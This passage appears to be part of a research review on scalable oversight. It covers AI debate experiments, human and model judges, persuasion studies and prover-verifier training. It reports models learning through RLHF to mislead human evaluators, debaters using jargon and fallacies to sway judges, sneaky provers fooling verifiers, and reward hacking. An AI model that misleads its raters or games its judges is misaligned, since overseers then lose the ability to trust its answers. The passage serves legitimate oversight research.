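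Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested language models as judges on nine sets of questions. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, most judges did better with a debate than without help. When nothing was hidden, as in questions about mathematics, science and logic, debate helped little or not at all. On these questions, one of the four judges did better with a debate, one showed no clear difference, and the weakest and the strongest did worse. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so it had no better reasoner to learn from.

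Part of the difference comes from how accurate the judge is without help. Almost any help improves the score of a judge who can't see the story, because she would otherwise have to guess. A judge who can see the whole problem may already be right most of the time, and a debate gives the wrong answer as much space as the right one.

Debate still beat the single adviser on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues concede that an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, so they also looked at advisers who defended their own answer, which is closer to ordinary life. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge with a single adviser.

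These advisers chose the right answer 84% of the time when nothing was hidden. Judges believed them about equally often whether they were right or wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1. A judge who always agreed with such an adviser would be right 84% of the time and catch none of its mistakes, so all of her accuracy would come from the adviser. When a second model argued against the adviser's choice, judges noticed far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

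An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), was more encouraging about people. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant or unaided people. They must have corrected some of the assistant's mistakes, which is indirect evidence of sensitivity. However, the assistant had not been set up to mislead them.

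### Human judges since 2025

Kenton and colleagues had no human judges, so they could not say whether people would do any better when the gap was in knowledge or skill. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had opinions. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consulting a single AI adviser that was right half the time. Because the researchers knew which claims were true, they could test whether the judges were sensitive to the truth, not just whether they were persuaded.

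In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and chose little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, as topics. They hid no text from the judges. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

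The rise is statistically significant, but judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved from 41% to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of about 92 judges, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about ten points either way, so 50% is within range. If the final figure is taken at face value, a verdict had a likelihood ratio of 57.6/42.4, or 1.4, compared with 88/12, or 7.3, for the debates about hidden stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The missing quotations may explain much of this gap, but Khan and colleagues also trained their judges, kept only the better ones, and allowed longer debates.

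Combining verdicts helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues took a vote among several people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further, although discussion had spread the right answer well in the logic-puzzle experiments. Unlike the debate topics, those puzzles had short arguments that anyone could repeat and check.

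Results varied widely when language models judged the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues also describe a result from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that may explain some of this variation. In that paper, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

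A judge's confidence also helps predict whether she is right. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, human judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' study, people whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. A novice can therefore do a little better by acting only on the debates that leave her sure. In Michael and colleagues' debates, though, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

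Debaters can also exploit the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated reminders of facts from the opening. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. With such a shift, a judge who would otherwise be right 65% of the time would be right about 74% of the time if the honest side used these tricks and 56% if the dishonest side did.

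Liu and colleagues measured persuasion separately from correctness, which is the right way to find out how much a trick helps a liar. But they kept only rewritten debates that had already changed the verdict of at least one language model, so ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect than they found. They also rewrote only one side at a time, and if both debaters used the same tricks, the effects might cancel out.

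### Training on approval

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the company adjusts the model so that its answers score well. If the raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, this process rewards answers that merely look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that training a model on human approval can teach it to mislead people without anyone intending it. Human evaluators found it harder to catch the trained model's wrong answers to reading questions and its faulty computer programs. The study measured sensitivity directly and found that the training reduced it. Researchers had told the models in the debate experiments to lie, but this model was only trained to get good ratings.

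Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Its work became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The training had not rewarded good explanations, so the model's explanations on the reading questions were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators answered "unsure". Accuracy and persuasiveness can therefore each improve without the other, and a novice who compared the two models by their explanations could easily prefer the less accurate one.

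Adding an opponent during training might help for the same reason it helps a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a third model decides. Carro and colleagues describe the results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, or earning high scores without doing the task properly. They also mention a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training against a weaker judge improved answers to mathematical problems, but debaters still learned to exploit the judge. The judges in such training are language models, so these results are only indirect evidence about people.

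### False explanations and many claims

A false statement may be more convincing when it comes with reasons. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) examines AI systems that misclassify news headlines and then justify the mistake. According to its full title, these systems were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation. The paper compares true with false explanations, so it bears on sensitivity, and its result implies a likelihood ratio below 1. If people believe deceptive explanations more often than honest ones, being convinced by an explanation is a slight reason to doubt it. A listener can't use this as a general rule, though, since most explanations don't come from a system designed to deceive.

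Length has a similar effect. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without any gain in accuracy. The experiment compared confidence with correctness, so it also concerns sensitivity.

The largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about persuasion. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after chatting for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment,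 an AI system raised about three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When limited to messages of human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive a group was, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. This is another case of claims being easier to make than to refute, though in these conversations there was nobody to refute them.

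Policy proposals have no answer key, so the changes in opinion measure only persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues had software check the claims, which gives some evidence about sensitivity. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims made people feel that they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did. Mistakes by the software would weaken the measured correlation, so the true figure could be somewhat higher, but it would have to be much higher before listeners could rely on their sense of being lied to.

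Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect of these conversations with AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about a single conversation, but people may talk to the same system every day.

Earlier experiments found that conversations with AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) concludes that they can also strengthen it. Its introduction raises the possibility that a large number of apparent facts is about equally persuasive whether the conclusion is true or false. If so, the earlier success was due more to the models' instructions than to the listeners' judgement.

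### Arguments that a weaker reader can check

Researchers can train the arguer to write arguments that the judge can check, instead of improving the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions to mathematical problems from incorrect ones. They trained a larger model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and incorrect ones that it would wrongly accept. They repeated this cycle so that the verifier would train on increasingly convincing incorrect solutions.

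This experiment also measured sensitivity in people. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging solutions meant to help them and worse at judging solutions meant to fool the verifier. Training therefore made honest solutions easier to check but deceptive ones more convincing, so a reader benefits only if she knows which kind she is reading.

Such training can also make a model less accurate, which researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by using two models. The solver only has to be right, and the translator puts its solution into a form that a weaker model can check. The translator has to be faithful, which means that it must preserve the solver's mistakes. For example, it must not turn a proof with a wrong factorisation into a valid one. The paper proves that faithful,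 checkable translation is exactly what the game rewards in equilibrium. Because the checker is also a model, this result doesn't show whether people can follow the translations.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers a human checker who may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If the first happens 10% of the time and the second 5%, at most 15% of false claims would survive one check, and about 0.3% would survive three independent checks. Estimating the 10%, however, requires claims already known to be false.

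### Questions nobody has answered

Measuring accuracy in these experiments requires an answer key, which limits the questions researchers can use. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used only questions on which all readers with unlimited time had agreed, so ordinary people could answer every one by reading the story. For harder questions, researchers can have experts supply the answers and novices act as judges. This resembles a patient listening to a doctor, but not the whole medical profession listening to a system that reasons better than any doctor. If no expert could find the flaw in an argument for a false answer, the answer key would list that answer as correct.

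Measurements from settled questions may also not apply to open ones. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the likelihood ratio of a convincing adviser fell from 5.7 to 2.2 when student debaters replaced GPT-4, on questions of the same kind. Nobody knows what it would be for a much better arguer on a question that no one has answered yet. The debaters in that experiment had read the story, so the honest one knew which side was right and where to find the evidence. On an open question, it may be that neither debater knows which side is right, and an obfuscated argument could leave both unable to find the flaw.

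Researchers could partly avoid this problem by recording verdicts now on questions whose answers will emerge later, such as whether a drug trial will succeed, and scoring the verdicts then. Goldman's eclipse prediction becomes exoteric in the same way. This would show how well people judge arguments about things that nobody knew at the time, including arguments from systems that reason better than they do. It would not work for a question such as whether moral statements can be true, because no later event will reveal the answer.
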